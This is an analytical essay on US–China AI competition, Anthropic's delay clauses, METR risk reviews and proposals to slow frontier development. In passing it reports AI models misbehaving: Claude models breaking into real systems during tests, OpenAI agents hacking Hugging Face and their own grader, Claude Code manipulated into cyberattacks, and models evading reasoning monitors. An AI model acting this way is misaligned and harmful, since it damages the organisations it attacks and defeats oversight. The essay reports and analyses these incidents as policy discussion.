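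Much depends on the word "soon", which the policy does not define. With an American lead of six to twelve months, a Chinese developer will "soon" have a comparable model if the word means a year, but not if it means three months. The same word appears in the clause about competitors' safety measures. If a foreign developer is clearly too far behind to count, both clauses can still apply. If it is close and can show that its safeguards are strong, the first clause cannot apply but the second can, so Anthropic would have to match its competitors' safeguards. If it is close and reveals nothing, neither clause can apply.

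A foreign developer may also be so secretive that Anthropic cannot tell how close it is. This has the same result, because Anthropic needs clear evidence before the first duty begins and strong evidence before the second. Under these clauses, uncertainty about a rival always favours carrying on. A policy could instead require a delay unless there was clear evidence of a dangerous rival. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to know whether a scenario applies, and says it will use its best judgment.

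Even when the duty to delay applies, it can expire before the safety work is finished. Suppose Anthropic is nine months ahead of every competitor and considers a lead of more than three months significant. If it stops and its nearest rival continues at the same speed, it has to wait up to six months, after which it may proceed even if it still has no strong argument that its model is safe. The clause commits Anthropic to using most of its lead for safety, but how long it must wait depends on how fast a rival progresses. Anthropic also decides for itself when its lead is no longer significant.

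A hostile foreign state also makes the security standard that Anthropic recommends stricter. Under the industry list, developers should secure their models against the strongest plausible attackers outside a credible safety regime. States and companies inside the regime would not have to treat each other as threats to their model weights. If China stays outside, American developers need protection against Chinese intelligence agencies to meet the standard. China's absence also makes it less likely that Appendix A will oblige Anthropic to meet it.

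Anthropic has to do extra work before it can cite a rival's existence as a reason to continue. If it judges that AI systems like its own pose a high absolute risk across the industry, and justifies continuing partly by the low marginal risk of its own models, it must publish a comparison with its competitors, explain the benefits of continuing, and list what it has done to warn the public and press for regulation. If marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, the risk report must be approved by both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company. These steps make the reasoning more visible and spread responsibility for it, but they don't oblige anyone to stop.

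### The clauses of OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI took a similar position in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework. It kept its safeguards as the default but reserved the right to lower them if another frontier developer built or released a highly dangerous system without comparable protection. OpenAI would first have to confirm rigorously that this had happened and judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

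OpenAI would have to confirm that a secretive Chinese developer had built a system with dangerous capabilities and lacked the safeguards before it could relax its own. Under Anthropic's Appendix A, however, the same secrecy is enough to keep the duty to delay from starting. OpenAI could easily confirm that a Chinese open-weight model had dangerous capabilities, because it could download and test the model. That would meet OpenAI's first condition, at least for the particular danger the model posed.

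In the 2025 versions of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind described some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, because they would protect society only if all the relevant organisations used them. It added that its own adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It did not promise, as OpenAI did, to stay more careful than the least careful developer, or say when it would delay, as Anthropic later did.

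Conditions like these can support a high standard if every developer can see that the others are meeting it, but they can also support a low one. If three companies each promise to be as careful as the other two, they keep that promise whether all are careful or all are careless. Only the measures that each company takes regardless of the others set a minimum, and for Anthropic those are the measures in the list of company plans.

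The expert panel behind a safety index that Forkast reported on thinks the minimum safety standard has fallen. It found that leading companies had weakened or voided earlier commitments to pause as they approached dangerous thresholds, a change it described as "moving goalposts".

### How much safer the careful developer is

The same index gives a rough comparison of developers. For existential safety, which covers controls against large-scale catastrophe, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all received a D+. DeepSeek received an F, as did the American company xAI and the French company Mistral. If Anthropic stopped and OpenAI or Google DeepMind took the lead, the new leader would be no worse by these grades. The argument is stronger if the new leader is DeepSeek or xAI, although the gap between a D+ and an F is not obviously large when no company in the industry got more than a C−. Letter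 grades from a panel are also a crude substitute for *pF* and *pL*.

In October 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a review of the part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) on misaligned models in high-stakes settings. In that part, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong capabilities they can hide, that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that its safeguards would probably limit the harm from less pervasive kinds. It also lists reasons it might be wrong, including that models may recognise tests more often than it believes and that their capabilities or tendencies may change suddenly as they grow.

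In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agree that the risk was probably low as of July. But they base this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and give less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They call the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and are not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they concluded that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

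This weakens the argument against stopping alone, at least where it depends on misalignment. If the risk is low because capabilities are limited, an equally capable model from a less careful developer has much of the same protection. That protection disappears as models improve, and the argument would then depend on whether Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training are better than its rivals'. METR's review does not show whether they are, because it did not compare Anthropic with other developers. The review was also fairly light, based only on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication, though it removed nothing.

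METR had much better access for a further assessment, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 5 November 2026. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its early-warning threshold for automated research. Zinner reports that METR calculated from Anthropic's private figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, against a threshold of 2. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed it by then.

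Outsiders have little chance of settling such questions themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic explained that the information could help other AI developers speed up. That may be a good reason, but it creates a problem for Anthropic's own policy, which requires strong evidence of competitors' safety before Anthropic will match them. A Chinese developer with a copy of Appendix A could reasonably conclude that it did not have strong evidence about Anthropic, because Anthropic withholds such evidence for fear of competitors.

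Anthropic has also made some serious mistakes. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. The models were taking hacking tests built by an outside partner, which had told them they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a faulty configuration connected them to the open internet. Anthropic searched about 141,000 test transcripts and disclosed three incidents in July. In August it found the fourth among transcripts that this search had missed, and a much wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as bad. Few developers would look that hard for their own failures or publish them, but Anthropic took seven months to find one of the incidents, which dated from January.

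The case that Anthropic is safer than other developers is stronger for misuse than for misalignment. Anthropic has filters against biological weapons in place, and Amodei says they have blocked possible attempts to build such weapons. Open-weight models offer no comparable protection. But a careful developer's withdrawal does the least direct damage in misuse, because an attacker who prefers an unguarded model can already use one. Customers who moved from Claude to a less guarded model would add to the risk only if some of them were dangerous and Claude had been preventing them from doing harm. The claim that the least careful developer will take over matters most for misalignment, where there is less evidence that Anthropic is much safer than its closest rivals.

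### The charge that Anthropic broke its promise

Critics say version 3.0 abandons a promise that Anthropic had made for exactly the situation in which keeping it would be hard. In October 2026 the policy advocate Nathan Calvin included it in a list of Anthropic's actions that seemed at odds with its public concern about safety. Mowshowitz summarises the complaint as being that the new policy drops the unilateral commitment to slow down or stop if Anthropic cannot give enough assurance about the risk. Calvin also objected that Anthropic had created a separate, weaker compliance framework with no binding provisions on models it uses internally.

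Anthropic's wording gives the critics some support. In its summary of the 2024 revision, the company said it still would not train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards. In the current policy, Anthropic describes the old commitment as one it made regardless of whether other frontier developers would do the same, though neither statement made the promise irrevocable.

An Anthropic employee gave the fullest reply on the day of the change, in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The company had always been able to revise the policy, and the text had always warned that it might give up key commitments if other developers did not adhere to similar ones. The employee admits that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic had bound itself irrevocably. Amodei told Calvin that the change was necessary for flexibility, and pointed to other decisions that had cost the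 company money, including its support for California's AI safety law, its strict biological filters, the delay of Claude Mythos and its refusal to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz accepts that these decisions were costly, but thinks that other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them.

Anthropic has a good defence against the charge that it broke its own rules. It changed the policy openly, through the policy's own procedure, before reaching the higher safety levels and without first training a model that the old rules forbade. It also said at the time that the situation it feared had not yet arisen. But the critics have the stronger argument about the purpose of the promise. A commitment to stop is most useful when stopping is costly and rivals are close, and Anthropic withdrew its commitment under those conditions. If the company can revise its policy whenever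 those conditions arise, its staff and rivals cannot learn much from the policy about what the company will do.

The same doubt applies to Appendix A, which Anthropic can amend with its board's approval after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company may well hold back even though it has no duty to. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that by 30 November it had paused the general release of new advanced models. But a foreign developer deciding whether to slow down as well would need some reason to believe that Anthropic will still be holding back in six months, and a policy that Anthropic can rewrite is weak evidence of that.

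## The case for keeping a lead over China

The argument for staying in the race to keep out less careful rivals would not apply to a Chinese developer that was exactly as careful as an American one. Many people in Washington and at American AI companies would still care a great deal which of the two built very capable AI first, because they worry about who will hold the power it brings. In the earlier formula, they assign a high value to *D*, the harm from a rival's victory even without a catastrophe.

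Supporters of keeping a lead over China argue that very capable AI may give military and political dominance to the first country that has it. An authoritarian government could use it to make its rule permanent and to coerce other countries. A slowdown that lets such a government take the lead may therefore do more harm than the accident it was meant to prevent.

### From capable AI to entrenched rule

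*2028*, a policy paper Anthropic published in May 2026, sets out this argument in detail. Authoritarian governments have always depended on people to carry out surveillance and repression, which has limited their reach, and AI that did this work would remove the limit. Anthropic points to Xinjiang, where Chinese security agencies already use facial recognition and biometric data on a scale people alone could not manage, and to China's export of this technology to other autocrats.

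The military argument for keeping a lead is that China could deploy new AI capabilities quickly. Its armed forces already buy commercial AI, including DeepSeek models that coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles, and Anthropic expects that a government could deploy a new capability within weeks. AI could also speed up research on chips, biotechnology and materials, so a lead in AI might grow into a lead in other technologies. If a Chinese lab had built a model like Claude Mythos Preview first, the Chinese state could have used it to break into American infrastructure before anyone had fixed the security flaws.

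Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, had made much the same case to a Senate subcommittee five months earlier. His *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (2025) describes a spying campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and attributed with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group manipulated Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, into attacking about 30 organisations, and the AI carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work.

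This incident helps answer the common criticism that a government can be authoritarian at home without threatening anyone abroad. But the attackers used an American model when American companies were ahead. The lead did not protect the victims, though better safeguards against misuse might have.

There is much less evidence that a lead of several months would let one country dominate the rest. Anthropic itself dislikes the word "race" because it suggests a finish line after which one side has won for good. Without one, a country that falls behind can catch up, and a short slowdown is less dangerous. Anthropic responds that advantages compound, because a developer with more computing power can run more experiments and find better algorithms, and its models then help build their successors. The case for never giving up the lead is therefore strongest if recursive self-improvement is close.

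### Two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic describes two scenarios for the competition in 2028. In one, the United States has closed the loopholes in its chip export controls, disrupted distillation by Chinese labs and sped up the use of AI in democracies. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and the lead is growing. When an American lab makes a breakthrough in 2028, China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030, which gives democracies time to set rules for the technology. Most of the world runs on American AI, and the United States can use its advantage to win China's cooperation on AI governance and trade.

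In the other scenario, the United States has left the loopholes open or relaxed its controls, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China adopts them faster across its economy and armed forces, its hackers get further into critical infrastructure, and its companies sell cheap, adequate models and data centres to poorer countries. Anthropic considers model intelligence the most important part of the competition, but thinks a country with slightly weaker models could still come out ahead by using them more widely.

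In this second scenario, the harm comes from an American lead too short to be useful. China does not overtake the United States, though Anthropic's introduction to the paper mentions that possibility. By the Politico estimate of June 2026, the world is already closer to the second scenario than to the first. Anthropic is therefore asking the United States to widen its lead, not just keep it.

The paper also gives a safety reason for wanting a wide lead. If the two countries are level, companies in both will feel pressure to release models without careful testing, and governments may be afraid to regulate. Anthropic adds that Chinese developers do less about safety. As of 2025, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results. In an American government test, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common method of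 bypassing safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. These figures support the claim that Chinese models are easier to misuse, but they don't show how well either country's developers could control a much more capable system.

The scenarios illustrate a policy and do not include probabilities. Neither includes a US slowdown or a loss of control over an AI system. They show why Anthropic fears a close Chinese rival, but they cannot show whether a slowdown would be worse than the risk it avoids.

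### Dominance as government policy

*America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House released in July 2025, begins by saying that America is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. The government's web page on the plan, *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, adds that "whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the global standards". The plan calls for removing "onerous" regulation, but also for enforcing chip export controls more strictly and having the government evaluate the national security risks of frontier models.

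President Donald Trump has repeated the aim since AI companies began to call for restraint. ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) reported that he answered Amodei's September essay by saying "whoever wins AI wins". Trump also suggested that winning would help deal with the technology's risks. House Speaker Mike Johnson wanted some safety measures, but none that would make America lose its edge over China.

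Anthropic wants a lead to prevent authoritarian control of the most capable AI and to gain time for setting rules. Dominance as the government describes it has no obvious stopping point, because if any loss of ground counts as a defeat, no lead is large enough to allow a slowdown.

### The postponed order of May 2026

On 21 May 2026, Trump called off the signing of an executive order on AI a few hours before the ceremony. The order would have set up a voluntary system in which developers gave federal agencies access to their most advanced models up to 90 days before release. It followed the alarm over Mythos Preview, and Anthropic and OpenAI had both indicated support. Trump told reporters that America was leading China and everybody else, and that nothing should "get in the way of that lead" (Dang and Quaggin, *Trump scraps signing AI executive order to keep 'lead' over China*).

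David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was Trump's AI adviser until March, had lobbied against the order. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) describes Sacks as believing that regulation would make the United States fall behind in a potentially existential race with China. Sacks reportedly told Trump that voluntary vetting would work like a licensing system and slow releases, and that a later administration could easily make it compulsory. Elon Musk of xAI and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, also spoke to Trump before the postponement, though PYMNTS noted that Musk denied pressing for it.

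China may not have been the main reason the signing of Trump's AI executive order did not go ahead. In Axios's *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026), a source said the main reason was that Trump "just hates regulation." One anonymous source can't prove this, but a president who dislikes regulation anyway has good reason to cite China, since that argument is harder to dispute.

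After a twelve-day postponement, Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) on 2 June without a ceremony. In *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, Lennett (2026) called the May draft "nearly identical" to the signed version. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, found two notable differences. The signed version gave the Commerce Secretary a consulting role and cut the government's early access from 90 days to 30. Some industry officials had wanted 14 days. The order also bars using its review system as authority for compulsory licensing.

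Worry about the lead, however much it really mattered to Trump, thus delayed a safety measure and probably helped weaken it. The original version seems unlikely to have reduced America's lead much, because taking part was voluntary and a company could have kept training its next model while officials examined the last one. A ninety-day delay could have cost the company some sales, but the government would have learned earlier what the model could do. Lawfare described this approach as "dominating AI by understanding it" when the order was still being prepared.

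### Moving faster or holding China back

In an early 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast, Amodei said that a country can stay ahead by accelerating or by holding back its adversary. Acceleration leaves less time to be careful, while export controls on chips, if they work, widen the lead without using up that time. In his example, a country two years ahead could spend six months making sure its systems are safe and still be 18 months ahead. A country with a six-month lead would use up all of it.

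Chhabra called access to advanced chips, and to the tools for making them, the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. The testimony asked the government to:

- keep strict controls on AI chips, including those a little below the best
- tighten American and allied controls on chipmaking equipment
- stop Chinese companies from renting computing power or using frontier models remotely
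- promote common voluntary standards for trustworthy AI among allies.

None of this requires American developers to speed up or slow down. Neither the testimony nor the May paper proposed a slowdown. The paper recommended that democracies adopt AI more quickly, and Amodei's call for pacing came four months later.

Sacks and Trump prioritize fast AI development at home and object mainly to a forced slowdown. In *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, Garekar (2026) quotes a post in which Sacks told companies frightened of their unreleased models to hold back if they liked, and to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". Sacks does not account there for the competitors who would carry on.

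The same administration has been willing to sell China fairly advanced chips. Six days after Chhabra urged senators to oppose exports of the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip, Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy it. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security began to consider such sales case by case, subject to security requirements (*Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China*, 2026). These sales can serve dominance if that means the world runs on American technology, but they work against it if it means having much better models than China. If the goal is better models, it is odd to refuse a 90-day voluntary review for fear of losing the lead while selling China the chips it is short of.

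*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported on 4 December that three export-control bills had cleared the last obstacle to joining the annual defence bill. One would bar sales to China of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, a generation ahead of the H200, for at least 18 months. The case for combining chip controls with caution at home depends on how much the controls slow China, which is disputed.

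### A system that nobody controls

A misaligned system is dangerous whoever builds it. The fear of authoritarian control depends on the AI doing what its owners want, because the Chinese Communist Party could not entrench its rule with a system it had lost control of. The more likely a loss of control is, the less it matters who wins, because a hurried American victory could end in the same disaster.

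People who want to keep the lead have two good replies. First, repression needs only AI that works fairly well, as the cameras in Xinjiang do, so a government could do great harm with systems far too weak to escape anyone's control. Second, a developer two years ahead has time to make its systems safe, which one with a close rival does not. The second reply works only for people who would use that time, such as Amodei, who wants to slow down. It doesn't work for anyone who opposes every delay on the grounds that it helps China.

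### Dominance by the winner

Anthropic's point that AI could replace the people who might refuse an unlawful order applies to every government, including the American one. Supporters of an American lead answer that democracies have courts, elections and a free press, and Chhabra hopes that if America wins, it will build transparency and due process into the technology. This is a strong reason to prefer American leadership to Chinese, but it depends on those safeguards surviving the same technology.

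Some of the US government's behaviour in 2026 is concerning. In June it used export control law to force the suspension of two Anthropic models because, as Garekar notes, there was no AI safety law to use. Kahn reported that it also stopped Anthropic from giving more companies access to Mythos, while looking less closely at OpenAI's plans for a model almost as capable. Both decisions may have had sound security reasons, but Anthropic was in a legal fight with the administration over a Pentagon contract at the time. O'Brien (2026), in *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*, quotes Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, who feared that the June order gave the head of the National Security Agency enough discretion to "weaponize" it against companies in conflict with the government.

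The US government has accepted some limits. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, a memorandum of 6 June bans the use of advanced AI for unauthorised or unlawful surveillance of US citizens. The ban does not cover people in other countries, who would also have to live with American dominance.

Power could also become concentrated in a company. In Anthropic's favourable scenario, a few labs, all American, lead the world. Anthropic writes that elected governments should be responsible for the rules, and Chhabra wants the armed forces to buy from several competing developers. Both would help, but Chhabra also asks for as large a lead as possible, and a very large lead would remove the main outside check on whichever government or company held it. The fear of Chinese dominance justifies a lead big enough to prevent it, which may be much smaller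 than the largest lead possible.

### How a declared race looks from Beijing

When one country announces that it means to dominate a technology with military uses, its rival has reason to speed up, even if the first country's motives are defensive. International relations scholars call this the security dilemma. Anthropic's paper contains a small example, a Chinese cybersecurity analyst's comment after the release of Mythos Preview that China was "still sharpening our swords" while the other side had mounted an automatic Gatling gun. Anthropic uses the quote to show how far ahead America might get, but it also shows how alarming American progress can look from China.

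Anthropic replies that China was competing long before the controls. Beijing began its main programmes to build a chip industry years earlier, and has put tens of billions of dollars into chips and AI. China is therefore unlikely to stop if America softens its language, though it might not spend as much or take the same risks. Despite the declared race, the two governments agreed in May 2026 to hold a dialogue on AI, according to Brookings.

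The size of the lead may matter more than the language. In Stafford and colleagues' game, a player too far behind to win by gambling waits instead. A secure American lead of two years might likewise persuade China that it was pointless to deploy systems it didn't understand. But China would see that lead coming, and would be most tempted to gamble while the lead was still growing and it still had a chance of winning.

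## The case for spending part of the lead on slowing down

A lead over China is also useful to people who care little about dominance, because it gives developers time for safety work. A developer that is a year ahead can spend a few months on that work and still expect to reach the next dangerous capability first. People who take this middle view agree that a reckless or authoritarian rival should not get there first, but they think a leader that never slows down wastes its advantage.

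If the follower's speed stays the same, the leader loses a month of lead for each month it postpones a capability. Stopping for three months uses as much of the lead as working at half speed for six. With a lead of six to twelve months at most, the United States could use no more than three to nine months if it wanted to keep three in reserve, and it could use them only once. The first months of delay are the least risky. A leader that goes from twelve months ahead to nine will probably still arrive first, but one that goes from four months to one may not. In the earlier formula, *a* falls slowly at first and then quickly.

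A single company can slow down for less time than the country can before losing its lead. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". The middle view therefore works best if American developers slow down together.

### Why developers want more time

Anthropic published much of the evidence that time was getting short in its June 2026 paper, *When AI builds itself*. In March 2024, its best model could complete software tasks that take a person about four minutes. Two years later, its best model could complete tasks that take a person 12 hours. The length of task that AI models can reliably complete used to double every seven months and now doubles about every four. At the old rate, a developer with a six-month lead had models that could handle tasks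 about 1.8 times as long as its follower's models could. At the new rate, the difference is about 2.8 times. Giving up a month of lead therefore means giving up more capability than it used to, but if the leader doesn't slow down, its safety staff also have a larger increase in capability to check each month.

Anthropic's models are also getting better at research. The company gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 managed a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview managed 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up. In another experiment, Claude agents studied how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Two researchers had spent about a week on the problem and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's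 best. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined working time, using about $18,000 of computing power. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

Anthropic still saw a large gap between AI and human researchers in judging which goals to pursue. It thinks progress could accelerate even if that gap remains, because each researcher would direct far more work. Human review would then become the bottleneck, and a developer with a close rival would be tempted to review less. In a text reprinted in the Genetic Literacy Project's *Recursive self-improvement* (2026), Anthropic called for a way to slow or pause frontier development and promised that its research arm, the Anthropic Institute, would help build the systems a credible slowdown would need.

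*Pacing the Frontier*, the employees' statement of July 2026, said that society "may need the option to buy time" and asked Washington to support work on such systems. It now has 1,386 signatories, including Amodei, Pachocki and the chief scientists of Google DeepMind and Meta AI. The wording was mild enough for people with different plans to sign. Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence, commented that the idea works only if countries carry it out together, and that doing it badly could make things worse. John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved.

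Pachocki's *An Alien Mind* gives a more technical reason for needing time. According to a Chinese summary, 华尔街见闻's *RSI真的来了*, Pachocki thinks both main ways to teach a model good behaviour are failing. Developers can reward good behaviour during training, but the lesson may not hold in situations the training did not cover. The OpenAI agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face that summer followed a rule against deceiving people to gain access, but did not treat hacking a company as wrong. Developers can also rely on the decency a model absorbs from human writing. But under heavy training on hard problems, the model learns to rationalise what it is inclined to do.

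OpenAI's main safeguard has been to read the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, but Pachocki reports that this is becoming less reliable. A commentary on Huxiu lists his reasons: models mix their reasoning with conversation and tool use, they are getting better at manipulating that reasoning, and stronger models can think well without writing anything down.

In Mowshowitz's paraphrase of the essay, Pachocki expects recursive self-improvement within a few years and says OpenAI will hold back further scaling on its own if necessary. He also says that OpenAI cannot solve the problem alone and that enforcing formal safety standards will take international coordination. The essay gives one example of restraint. OpenAI believed that a little more computing power would bring another jump in mathematical ability, but saved it for automated research on alignment, 华尔街见闻 reports. This slowed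 one capability without slowing the company much. OpenAI announced the same day that its AI agents were doing 3.1 days of work for every day a person worked, as Constantin (2026) reported in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*.

The Huxiu commentary finds two contradictions in Pachocki's position. He wants to use an automated researcher that nobody fully understands to solve the problem of not understanding AI. He also wants everyone to slow down while arguing that OpenAI needs strong models quickly for defence, and the commentary predicts that OpenAI will get the models but the slowdown won't happen. The first objection is serious, though people could check some of an automated researcher's results without understanding how it reached them. The second is weaker, because a leader can consistently want to stay ahead and want everyone to go more slowly, but it has to show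 followers that it will slow down too.

### Amodei's plan

In September, Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind about the pace of progress. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was the Hugging Face incident, which convinced him that misalignment was no longer a distant problem. The agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the system that was grading them. They did little economic damage, but Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

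His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators ongoing access, much like an employee's. Anthropic committed to this on its own.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

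In November, Amodei restated the third step as seeking coordination with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls".

Amodei thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have been wasted, and compares studying alignment on that year's models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models misbehave in revealing ways, so researchers can test a remedy on a real failure. This is a good argument for slowing down now rather than three years ago. By the same reasoning, next year's models would be even more informative, but if Amodei is right about the swarm, waiting for them could be very dangerous.

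Amodei still rejects a pause, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes people can build AI safely. The first reason applies mainly to a pause long enough to use up the lead, but the second also applies to slowing down, since each month of delay postpones medical discoveries. Amodei accepts this because he thinks a modest delay would greatly reduce the risk.

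Amodei rejects the objection that slowing down would hand the lead to China. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) summarises his argument that the United States has other ways to hold China back, and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Amodei backs three bills to strengthen export controls. Mowshowitz agrees with him on export controls but thinks that even the best safety practices at Anthropic are "woefully inadequate", so he is less impressed by the idea of leading others towards them.

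### Evaluators, waiting periods and a delayed training run

Embedded evaluators would check that a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as the finished models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic has begun working with some embedded evaluators. They would not slow anything down by themselves, but without them a company's rivals would have to take its word that it was going slowly, and might reasonably refuse to slow down themselves.

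A waiting period gives the evaluators something definite to check. In his November essay, Amodei proposed that a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities should not help improve later models for an initial 60 to 90 days. A government agency could make the period much longer. The aim is to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which each model builds its successor without human intervention or understanding.

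This is more selective than a pause. The company could still use the new model for safety research during the wait, while the capabilities staff kept using the old one. Separating safety work from capabilities work would be hard to enforce, because a model that repairs faulty training code makes the next model both safer and easier to build.

Lotz reports that Anthropic will try a 14-day wait for each of its models that "advances the frontier". It has also delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve alignment and to protect the model's weights from theft. The run moved from November to January, according to *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026). Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary. The time spent on security may help preserve the lead, because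 a rival that stole the weights would catch up at once.

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, has estimated how much time each measure would gain. Lifland (2026) presents the estimates in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, using two milestones. The first is full automation of AI research, by an AI as good as the best human researchers. The second is an AI that can do nearly all white-collar work.

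| Measure | Median delay | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months to full automation of AI research, and 3.5 to 5 months to automation of nearly all white-collar work | The rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model |
| Waiting period of 14 days | About 2 weeks and 4 weeks to the same milestones | The wait applies throughout the period in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development |
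| Six-week delay of one training run | 2 to 3 days to the arrival of dangerous capabilities | Other research continues during the delay |

All of these figures come from the Project's own model of AI progress, and those for the long waiting period are midpoints of wide ranges. Lifland calls the assumption about small improvements generous. Amodei's rule would cover only models with significantly greater capabilities, so a company might avoid the wait by improving its models in small steps, which could make the real delay shorter. Lifland also thinks the Project's model slightly underestimates the effect of the delayed training run.

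An example with invented numbers shows why a wait delays research by less than the length of the wait. Suppose a new model would double the speed of research. During a 90-day wait, the company does work at the old speed that would have taken 45 days with the new model, so the wait sets it back 45 days. If the new model made research only a quarter faster, the same work would have taken 72 days and the delay would be 18 days. These delays add up over successive models, which may be why the later milestone moves further.

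Amodei calls the six-week delay "very substantial", while Lifland's estimate makes it look almost trivial, because they are measuring different things. Customers may get the next model six weeks late, which matters a great deal when competitors are a few months behind. But Anthropic's researchers keep working in the meantime, so the more dangerous models that come later are delayed very little. The delay therefore probably reduces Anthropic's long-run lead by less than Amodei's remark suggests. It could still be worthwhile if it makes this model safer or harder to steal, which Lifland's figure does not measure.

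A company that waits alone also cannot make its competitors wait. A legal requirement would spread the burden among all American developers, which is probably why Amodei can propose a waiting period several times longer than the one Anthropic has adopted.

Besides waiting periods, Amodei wants legislation to require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and to let the government block both releases and internal training that pose an unacceptable risk. Lifland supports these powers, though he expects disputes over what counts as unacceptable because the science of measuring risk is poor. To slow the frontier, Amodei favours blocking models whose capabilities pass a threshold without matching improvements in safety and security. The Project prefers caps on the computing power that companies devote to AI research. A cap would slow harmless research too, but an inspector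 could enforce it without first deciding whether a model was safe.

### The antitrust obstacle and the White House accord

In principle, American developers could agree to slow down together without waiting for legislation. But Amodei warns that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support. The Sherman Act of 1890, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed to release no stronger models until the spring, or to train at half speed, they would be agreeing to limit what they sell. Courts treat agreements between competitors to restrict output as some of the clearest violations of the act. Such agreements can lead to criminal charges, and customers or rivals who suffer losses can sue for triple damages.

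Good intentions may not protect companies from antitrust law if they agree to slow down. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected an argument that competition on price would endanger public safety, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Such arguments meet suspicion because companies that agree to go slowly are often protecting their profits. In 1969, for example, American carmakers settled a government lawsuit that accused them of conspiring to delay pollution controls. A judge would have to distinguish an AI slowdown from an agreement to protect profits.

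Antitrust law does not stop a company from deciding on its own to slow down, as Anthropic has done, and companies have more freedom to share safety techniques than to agree on release dates. Congress could exempt a joint slowdown, or it could impose the same limits on every developer, which would make an agreement unnecessary. Without Congress, the government may not have enough power under existing law to impose such limits. A reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's blog points out that no statute explicitly mentions frontier training runs or caps on capabilities, and that the courts have recently read the president's emergency economic powers narrowly. This is a real difficulty, although the comment is not a legal opinion.

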